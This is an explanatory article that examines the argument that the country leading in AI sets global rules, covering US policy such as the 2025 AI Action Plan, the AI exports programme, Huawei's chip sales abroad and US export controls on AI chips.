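# The US Lead in AI and the Argument That Whoever Dominates the Technology Sets the Rules

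## The argument and its history

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2017, a growing number of politicians, officials and company heads, most of them American, have argued that the country that gains and keeps the lead in AI will set the rules that others have to follow. President Donald Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", as quoted in MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet*. His administration's AI Action Plan, in the text annotated for CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), says, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, wants America to "dominate and set the rule of law". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has written that the real threat to AI safety is "letting any nation other than the United States ...". Transformer's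 *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, quotes both Karp and Bessent.

All sides of the debate share some terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Training and running one takes compute, or computing power, from very large numbers of specialised chips. Many American companies keep their models on their own machines and sell access, while many Chinese companies release open-weight models, meaning that they publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run the model. The AI stack is the chips, data centres, models, software and applications that an AI service depends on. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

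### The four steps

Holders of the argument seldom set it out in full. It has four steps:

1. AI gives great economic and military power.
2. The country in the lead keeps its lead long enough to use that power.
3. The lead converts into rules that others follow.
4. The leader's rules would be better than its rival's.

They conclude from these steps that speed and staying ahead matter more than most other aims. The conclusion depends on every step, so someone who thinks AI is enormously powerful but expects rivals to catch up within months has little reason to accept it. The last step also compares only American rules with Chinese ones, leaving out rules that the two countries might write together or that others might write.

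Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the conclusion but state clearly that a government acting on it would avoid any rule that slows its own developers and would slow its competitors where it could. Calls to avoid slowing domestic developers are common in American politics. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on uses such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release, warned that it would give China the lead. OpenAI's comments to the government on the Action Plan, according to Transformer, invoked China in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. In January 2026 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said he worried that 1,200 different state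 laws could lose America the race, as Fortune reported in *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026).

Companies that ask for lighter regulation in the name of national survival stand to benefit from it. That is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make the claims false.

### Four kinds of rules

"Rules" can mean at least four things here, and a country may be strong in one and weak in another. The first is technical standards, the specifications that let products from different makers work together, such as the shape of a USB plug. The second is suppliers' terms, such as the conditions a developer must accept to sell through an app store. The third is national laws that have effect abroad. A bank in Zurich asks new customers whether they are American citizens because US tax law penalises foreign banks that fail to report their American clients.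 The fourth is agreements between states, such as those that let a letter cross a border on the sender's stamp.

Of these, only the supplier's terms follow at all directly from having the best product. To get a standard adopted, a country usually needs other firms and governments to support it. A law reaches abroad when foreigners need access to the market it governs, and a treaty needs other countries to sign it. The claim that a lead in AI lets a country set the rules is therefore four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

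Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, draw a related distinction between being ahead and having followers. They point out that Usain Bolt was the fastest sprinter in history, but his competitors never regarded him as their leader. Sebastian Coe, by contrast, ran World Athletics after winning his Olympic medals, and in that role he could change the sport. Buying a leader's technology does not make the buyer a follower either. Toyota's engineers, for example, studied Ford's assembly line and imported American machinery, and Japanese firms went on to redefine world standards in carmaking.

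Part of this is true by definition, since Fang and Zhang count a state as a technological leader only if others accept its norms. Their stronger evidence is the case of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Its products were good and cheap, yet the United States banned them and many other countries did the same, so a strong product did not lead other countries to follow China. But the case also shows American influence, which didn't come from selling better 5G equipment.

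### A threshold or a market share

The argument comes in two versions, which share a conclusion and not much else.

In the threshold version of the argument, whoever first reaches some level of AI, usually AGI or superintelligence, gains a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2014 as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this version in his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", a forecast that The New Atlantis discussed in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

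Aschenbrenner makes his argument about power in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. He argues that once AI systems can do the work of scientists and engineers, a country could run billions of them day and night, and a century of military progress might fit into less than a decade. His example of a technological gap in war is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but by his estimate the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be as decisive, and thinks it could allow a country to defeat even an opponent's nuclear forces. If AI progress becomes very fast, he thinks a lead of months might be enough.

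People in this camp expect even such a short lead to last because they think it will grow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains their reasoning. Once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves it fastest, so any existing gap widens. The leader could then force all other AI programmes to stop. The paper adds that this argument assumes people can keep a superintelligence under control. Those who doubt that assumption expect the same race to end in human extinction or permanent disempowerment, whoever wins.

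Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should first secure its lead and then use it to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". Once China can see that it has lost, he thinks America should offer it non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for a regime against the spread of dangerous AI. He also wants the lead to be long, because a leader two years ahead could stop for six months to make its systems safe, while one only two months ahead could not. On whether American rules would be better, he says he doesn't know what the right values are but trusts democracies because they can experiment and correct their mistakes.

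The argument relies heavily on a loose comparison with the Gulf War. The coalition already had its guided bombs and tank sights when the fighting began, whereas a country ahead in AI would still have to turn that lead into weapons. Aschenbrenner concedes that many frictions could slow this down. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, went back over the dated forecasts in his essay and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, which a country needs to set rules for the rest of the world.

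If a finish line of this kind exists, the pressure to race is severe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express it as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, with these payoffs (the first number in each cell is country A's):

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, since it gets 4 rather than 3 if B holds back and 2 rather than 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if neither had raced. Only the order of the numbers matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the table misdescribes the real choice. Racing makes disasters such as loss of control or a preventive war more likely, and these would hurt the winner too. A country that races also gives its rival a reason to race, so neither can treat the other's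 choice as fixed.

In the market-share version of the argument, the race has no finish line, because a country's influence grows with the share of the world that uses its technology. Axios's *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) summarises an interview in which Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, described the race as a contest over chips, models and applications together, and said of winning that "the metric is market share". Sacks told an audience in Pittsburgh that America has won if its companies hold 80% of the market in five years, and that something has gone very wrong if Huawei holds 80%, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. On another occasion, covered in MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*, he applied the 80% figure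 to the world's compute. A country could reach one of these targets and miss the other. For example, American chips running Chinese models would count towards the compute target.

Sacks has also turned against the threshold idea outright. In an August 2025 post, he called the situation "Goldilocks", with five big American companies competing at the frontier and no model pulling away from the rest. Axios reported the post in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

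The threshold version depends mainly on steps 1 and 2, that AI gives overwhelming power and that the lead survives until the leader crosses the threshold. Step 3 then follows almost automatically, because a state that could defeat every rival could also dictate rules to them. The market-share version can assume less about AI's power, but it depends more on step 3, since people who use American technology must also end up under American rules. It also needs a form of step 2 in which customers stay, perhaps because of lock-in, where an early choice persists because changing it later costs too much. Without lock-in, it is hard to see why the matter is urgent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a contest without a decisive prize is a race at all, because the countries behind can catch up in time. They note that nobody speaks of a GDP race.

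The difference matters for policy. Anyone who expects a threshold wants to keep advanced chips away from China, but if market share matters most, there is a case for selling them. Transformer describes roughly this shift from the Biden administration to Trump's second one, though the talk of a race did not change.

### From 2017 to 2024

American fears of losing an AI race took hold in 2017. On 20 July that year China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a development plan for AI, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The planners wrote of building a "first-mover advantage" and wanted Chinese companies to lead in writing international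 standards, to help sell Chinese products abroad. The link between leading in AI and making the rules was thus familiar in Beijing too. The planners also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, among other things, and they called for cooperation on international rules.

Six weeks later, on 1 September, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world". People have quoted the line ever since, usually without the rest of his remarks. Putin also said that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly (Associated Press, 2017, *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'*). He promised that if Russia came to lead, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it does its nuclear technology (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir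 Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). Putin accepted that AI brings great power and therefore warned against dominance, as one might expect from the president of a country that was not leading in AI.

In Washington the argument gained official standing through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security officials set up by Congress. Its 756-page final report came out on 1 March 2021, as The War Zone noted in *U.S. 'Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete' With China On AI*. In the *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which summed up the report, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Robert Work wrote that America "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They took seriously China's ambition to overtake it within a decade, and asked for $40 billion for AI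 research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories. They called the contest a "values competition", and their case did not depend on it having a finish line. They pointed to China's use of AI for surveillance and repression, and wanted democracies to build privacy protection into technical standards. This is the most concrete form of the argument's fourth step, because Schmidt and Work named both a kind of rule and a difference between the two sides.

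The threshold version became central to the debate after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. According to Transformer, more of Biden's officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. In 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that an alliance of democracies build up its AI quickly, restrict its rivals' access to chips, and offer AI's economic benefits to countries that accepted liberal democracy.

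The idea reached Congress as a formal recommendation on 19 November 2024. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, made it the first of 32 proposals in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The commission said Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Manhattan Project was the crash programme that built the first atomic bombs. The commission wanted the new programme to give AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term government contracts, and to give the supplies they need a top defence priority rating. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

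The same day, The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, objected that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". The commissioners' case was weakest on whether China was also racing to build AGI, since China's main AI programme since then does not mention it. American officials had heard a similar claim in 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One of them later concluded that it was a sales pitch, Transformer reports.

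### Two anxieties

The argument persists partly because Americans fear that China will overtake them. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, which took first place on a public ranking of coding ability. Sacks called the result "concerning" and used it to argue for lighter regulation, as Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

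People in other countries worry about depending on the United States. *Dominance to dependence*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, described an American approach that keeps advanced technology from China and shares the best of it mainly with "trusted allies", leaving every other country to wonder whether it qualifies. Allies have also raised questions about dependence. In Denmark, an Aalborg University course on AI governance has students read Aschenbrenner and asks them whether their country should align fully with Washington or seek European autonomy, and what dependence on AI would mean for its security. The American and foreign fears reinforce each other. An American who hopes for 80% of the world's compute is hoping for something a Dane or a Turk may want to avoid, and governments that fear dependence have a reason to look for other suppliers.

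Each of the main cases bears on particular steps of the argument. The AI Action Plan assumes step 3, that exports bring rules with them. Export controls on chips test whether a government can prolong a lead (step 2), and the performance of Chinese models shows how long the lead is. China's AI+ programme, which aims to spread AI through the economy, raises the question of whether power comes from having the best model or from using AI most widely (step 1). The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 tests steps 2 and 3 on a weapon whose power nobody doubted. Countries behind in a technology have sometimes set rules for it, which is evidence against step 3 for at least some kinds of rule. The 2026 dispute over slowing AI down concerns step 4 and the conclusion that speed should come first.

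## America's AI Action Plan of 2025

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) in late July 2025, and it remains the clearest official statement of the market-share version of the argument. Its introduction says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and reap "broad economic and military ...". An ecosystem, in this sense, is the AI stack together with the companies that sell it and the developers and customers who use it. A country could therefore have the best model in the world and still have the smaller ecosystem if few people abroad used its products.

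The White House's comparison of the contest with the space race gives little support to the claim about standards. The space race had a clear endpoint, a moon landing. The main treaty on outer space came out of negotiations that included the Soviet Union, and it dates from 1967, two years before Americans landed on the moon.

### The measures

The summary of the plan on the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* web page groups the measures under three aims. To speed up innovation, the government is to remove regulation, encourage open-weight models and get businesses and its own departments to use more AI. To build infrastructure, it is to grant permits faster, expand the electricity grid, revive chip manufacturing and train the workers for all this. The measures for dealing with the rest of the world are:

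- export American AI to allies and partners
- counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies
- enforce the export controls on AI chips more strictly
- close loopholes in the controls on chip-making equipment
- bring other countries' protective measures into line with American ones
- keep the US government at the forefront of testing frontier models for national security risks
- invest in biosecurity.

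The White House hopes these measures will turn America's present advantage into "an enduring global alliance". Exports would enlarge the American AI ecosystem abroad. The measure on international bodies suggests that the White House did not expect exports to be enough. If the largest ecosystem set standards by itself, American diplomats would have little reason to contest Chinese influence in the committees that write them.

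### How sales could turn into rules

The usual account of how an ecosystem produces rules starts with habit. Students and engineers learn one vendor's tools, such as CUDA, the software that the American chip designer Nvidia provides for programming its chips. They build applications with those tools, and their employers hire more people who know them. Every new application makes leaving harder, because the employers would have to rewrite and retest it. The vendor's choices then begin to work like rules. It decides which customers to serve, what records they must keep and what its model will refuse to do. Smaller suppliers copy the vendor's formats so that their products work with its own, and a format that everyone copies is a technical standard even if no committee voted on it.

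David Sacks said, "We want our technology to become the standard", according to MeriTalk. He complained that Biden's officials had treated diffusion, the spread of a technology, as a dirty word, even though, he said, it is how technology companies win. Guy (2026), in *America's AI strategy must be built to win*, likewise expects the contest to depend on "whose platforms entrepreneurs build upon" and thinks Washington pays too much attention to who has the most advanced system at a given moment.

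There are reasons to expect strong lock-in in AI. Marietje Schaake, quoted in Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), points out that AI is deeply embedded in critical processes such as infrastructure and defence, which makes it expensive to replace. She adds that it changes so quickly that alternative suppliers struggle to stay competitive.

An example with invented figures illustrates how much power this gives a vendor. A bank runs 40 applications on an American company's AI service and pays $10 million a year. A rival offers an equally good service for $7 million. Moving would cost the bank the following:

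| Cost of moving (illustrative) | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting and retesting applications | 40 × $150,000 | $6.0 million |
| Retraining staff | 200 × $5,000 | $1.0 million |
| Paying the rival for six months while the old service still runs | ½ × $7 million | $3.5 million |
| Total | | $10.5 million |

Moving would save the bank $9 million in fees over a three-year contract but cost $10.5 million, so the bank stays with the more expensive service.

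The cost of moving also limits the terms the American company can set. Spread over three years, that cost is $3.5 million a year, and the difference in price already takes up $3 million of it. The company can therefore impose terms that cost the bank up to another $0.5 million a year. If it required the bank to verify the identity of everyone who uses the service, the bank would comply if doing so cost $400,000 a year but would leave if it cost $600,000. Lock-in lets a vendor make rules for its customers only up to a limit, and a vendor that charges high prices has less room for unwelcome rules.

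The result depends heavily on the cost of rewriting software. If AI coding tools cut that cost from $150,000 to $30,000 per application, the whole move would cost $5.7 million and the bank would switch. Better AI could therefore weaken the lock-in that the market-share version of the argument relies on.

### Where the chain can break

The Action Plan's support for American open-weight models would enlarge the American ecosystem but give up much of the control that a larger ecosystem is supposed to bring. A vendor can change the terms only for customers who still need something from it, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it on their own machines, or pay another company to run it, whatever the developer decides later.

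Customers can also change models quickly. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. People who use such a platform probably want to be able to switch, so they are not typical. But such a large shift would be unlikely if customers were strongly locked in to any one model.

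Lock-in to chips is probably stronger, though software that runs on several makes of chip weakens it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it had tuned the model for Huawei's Ascend chips and for CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. It had also given early access to Huawei but not to the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD. But DeepSeek published V4 in standard formats that also work with CUDA-based software, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) explains. A developer in São Paulo can therefore use the Chinese model on American chips without having to choose one country's ecosystem.

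Governments may also refuse to choose between the United States and China. The most detailed critique of the American export effort, Winter-Levy and Tawil's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), points out that governments most want to hedge between Washington and Beijing in the markets where China is a credible alternative. It also cites France, which is moving its health data off Microsoft's Azure cloud. France is an ally and was already a customer, so the lock-in argument implies that it should have stayed. A government that worries about dependence counts independence as a benefit of switching, and may switch even when the expense would deter a bank.

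In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a television interview that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World, the remark so angered Chinese officials that they steered developers away from the Nvidia chips he hoped to sell. China could do that because it has its own chip and model companies, but poorer countries have fewer alternatives. Phenomenal World argues that American and Chinese suppliers both offer these countries leased access to AI platforms, without the transfer of know-how that once helped China build its own industries. If that is right, the poorest countries will find it hardest to switch suppliers.

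### The export programme

On 23 July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of the whole American AI stack. On 1 April 2026, the department invited proposals from groups of companies. William Kimmitt, who heads the department's International Trade Administration, said the aim was for the world's AI infrastructure to be "built on American technology, standards, and values".

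Each group had to offer a package with five layers: computing hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that the Commerce Department presumes a package has enough American content if at least 51% of its hardware's value originates in the United States. Applicants also had to name a target country or region and identify the foreign competitors active there. A second law-firm summary, Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), adds that Chinese companies may not take part and that packages must exclude Chinese technology from all key layers. Americans must also own at least 51% of the company that supplies the model or adapts an open-weight one.

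Companies had sent in 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS (2026) reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* that officials had expected a third as many and worried that they had too few staff for the work.

On 16 November the department announced the first 33 packages. By then the US government had begun to write "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI", so the scheme is now called the American SI Exports Program. The 33 packages have 19 lead companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, because several companies lead more than one. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes Salesforce's package, which combines the company's cloud service, its data-management software, its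 own and other companies' models, and a platform for running AI agents. American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". The sellers get faster reviews of export licences, introductions to foreign governments and priority when they seek federal loans.

Selection gives the 33 groups government support but not an export contract, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. A second route opened on 30 November for companies pursuing a particular foreign deal, and they need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. This will probably suit buyers better, but it also ties them less closely to American technology, since a customer who buys only American chips can get models and applications elsewhere.

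The largest numbers come from agreements that the Commerce Department makes directly with governments. On 23 November it agreed with Qatar to license the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. These are the most the department will allow, and the announcement does not include the number delivered. The department had already made similar deals with other countries in the region.

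Winter-Levy and Tawil doubt that the export programme adds much to what companies would have sold anyway. Its first project was in South Korea, a long-standing ally. They would rather see the government back deals in "swing states" that might otherwise choose China, and for uses that customers would find hard to move to another supplier later. They recognise that this is difficult, because the deals that most need government help are also the most likely to lack a sound business case, and Washington's visible involvement may put buyers off in many countries. The programme's rules do favour proposals for markets where American involvement could decide whether a buyer chooses American or Chinese technology, but the government leaves the choice of markets largely to the companies that apply.

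### Huawei abroad

Chinese companies also sell AI abroad, and Huawei is the most important of them in chips. It expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, but Tom's Hardware attributes the forecast to orders from Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

Most news about Huawei's AI chips abroad concerns possible sales. In June 2026, the company was considering bringing them to Latin America, according to Patrick (2026) in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*. It has also bid to build a data centre for the Egyptian government, and Trump's officials have been preparing a counterbid. Malaysia may be its first big success. By September 2026, the Malaysian government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give the country more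 control over its data, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. No other foreign government is known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

Huawei's main difficulty is making enough chips. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, said in 2026 that the company could not meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full international expansion, though it supplied limited volumes to a few countries. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, which reported his remarks, a chip that Huawei plans for 2027 should reach half the speed of Nvidia's H200, which came out in 2023, on one common measure of training speed. Huawei makes up for this by linking very large numbers of chips, which takes a lot of electricity and makes its systems less attractive wherever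 customers can buy American ones.

For now, Huawei's sales are far too small to justify fears that it will take over the world's data centres. *China narrows America's AI lead as Huawei expands its global tech footprint* (Compton, 2026) reports one such warning, which the former State Department official Keith Krach gave in August 2026. The longer term is harder to judge. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, by the consultancy American Global Strategies, argues that within a few years Beijing could offer developing countries a competitive stack and so bind them into "Chinese technical standards and governance norms".

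Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that China's protected home market and enormous production capacity together let its companies cut costs and pay for research. No single Western market can match that, so Rhodium thinks America and its allies can keep their edge only by pooling demand and production. The export programme does this only in part. Allied companies may join a group, but the lead company must be American, and the 51% test favours hardware made in the United States over hardware made by allies.

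### Sales and authority

Sacks's test of victory, an 80% share for American companies or American computing, is hard to apply. Sriram Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, but Axios noted that this would be difficult, especially for Chinese products. Counting tokens would also give idle chat the same weight as a tax office's work, although the tax office is far more likely to have trouble switching providers.

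The more serious objection is that sales do not give the seller authority over rules. Even if American companies reached a market share of 80%, the Indonesian parliament could still pass an AI law, and the companies would have to obey it or leave the country. With a share that large, they would have more to lose by leaving. A customer who buys an American package accepts the conditions in the contract but doesn't take on American views about privacy, copyright or the use of AI in war.

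Barack Obama wanted America to write the rules through the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement whose members would have accepted common rules by signing it. "We can't let countries like China write the rules of the global economy," he said in October 2015 while arguing for the agreement, as quoted in Phenomenal World. Trump withdrew from it in January 2017. The partnership would have bound governments directly, whereas the export programme has to rely on habits and contracts.

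Supporters of the market-share version can reply that this understates the influence of habits and contracts. Governments tend to regulate whatever their citizens already use, and few write AI rules from scratch. If American products are not available, those citizens may use Chinese ones. Sacks argued for speed in July 2026, warning that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down", Axios reported. Sales can also come with conditions that governments accept. The U.S. Department of Commerce's agreement with Qatar sets strict requirements for physical security, remote access and checks on customers, and American officials will monitor Qatar's compliance.

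The Qatari conditions are the best evidence for the reply, because a foreign government accepted American rules to get American technology. However, the conditions are fairly narrow, since they concern who may use the chips and leave Qatar to decide most of what it does with AI. Qatar accepted them because it wanted scarce chips that it could not get without an American licence, not because of market share or habit. The conditions therefore depend on American law and the lack of a good substitute. If Huawei could supply enough comparable chips, Qatar could ask for easier terms.

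Such conditions can also drive customers away. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) came out in the same week that the Commerce Department announced its 33 packages. It requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report what they do, so an American company can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. This gives governments that want control over their own data a reason to consider Huawei, although Trump's officials warned in 2025 that using its Ascend 910C could violate American export rules.

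## US export controls on AI chips

Qatar accepted American conditions because it could not get enough advanced chips any other way. Since October 2022 the United States has used the same dependence against China through export controls, which are legal limits on supplying listed goods, software or services to certain countries or users. The controls are the clearest case of one country using a technological lead to bind others. A chip factory in Taiwan and a data centre in Malaysia have to turn away Chinese customers because of American law.

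### Where the power comes from

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design many of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. South Korean companies and America's Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. All these companies are hard to replace, and all are in the United States or in places that rely on it for their security. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines and cannot yet make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities.

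The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to the foreign companies. If a factory abroad makes a listed chip with American technology, software or equipment, the United States treats the chip much as if it had been made in America. Practically every advanced factory uses some American tools, so TSMC needs American permission to make AI chips for Huawei. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the chip stays under American control even after a foreign company builds it into a server. A company that ignores the rules risks fines and a place on the Entity List, a blacklist that restricts its access to American technology. For most chipmakers, these penalties would cost far more than losing their Chinese customers.

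In May 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, warned companies worldwide against using Huawei's Ascend chips. The bureau presumes that these chips needed an American licence and never got one. According to *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (Snyder, 2025), anyone who buys, finances or repairs the chips may therefore be breaking American law. This means a foreign government can fall under American rules without buying anything from America.

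The rules define their limits by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

### From 2022 to the diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued the first controls on 7 October 2022, to keep China from using advanced chips to modernise its military. They covered chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China whose connections were just slow enough to be legal. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the connection speed criterion with one based on performance density, which is computing power relative to chip size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*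 (2023) describes this change and the extension of licence requirements to 43 countries, which was meant to stop chips from reaching China through intermediaries. In December 2024 the Bureau added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, and claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made products.

Chinese demand moved abroad. Companies headquartered in China could no longer buy the best chips, but they could apparently still rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what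 Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide for exports of AI chips, favoured 18 close partners and limited how much computing power most other countries could import. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that the rule also restricted exports of the parameters of advanced models. Companies were due to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May Trump's officials announced that they would not enforce the rule, saying that it stifled innovation, was too complex and harmed relations with other countries.

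The diffusion rule suited the threshold version of the argument better than the market-share version, because a country limited to a quota of American chips has a reason to buy more from Huawei.

### Selling to China again

The Trump administration then began to allow some sales to China itself. In August 2025 it agreed to license the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*. In December Trump approved the much stronger H200, though not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally changed the policy from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies for this review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below a set limit.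 An independent American laboratory must test the chips, sales must not delay orders from American customers, and shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States.

The Chinese government then kept most of the chips out. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress that very few H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August Beijing was letting in limited numbers under its own import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter (*Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion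 in sales?*, 2026).

Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that the company said on 17 November it had stopped shipping them to China, but gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied harder for these sales than anyone else, had resigned as chief executive five days earlier.

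On 16 November the Bureau issued a rule on rented computing. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s by the figure above, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar number. Data centres that already rent out more than this have 90 days, or until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the requirement also applies to training models for Chinese companies.

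The rule's legal basis is uncertain. For years the Bureau advised companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It had also pressed Congress for a law giving it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House passed such a bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it when the rule came out. The Bureau now maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, a claim that *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks at length.

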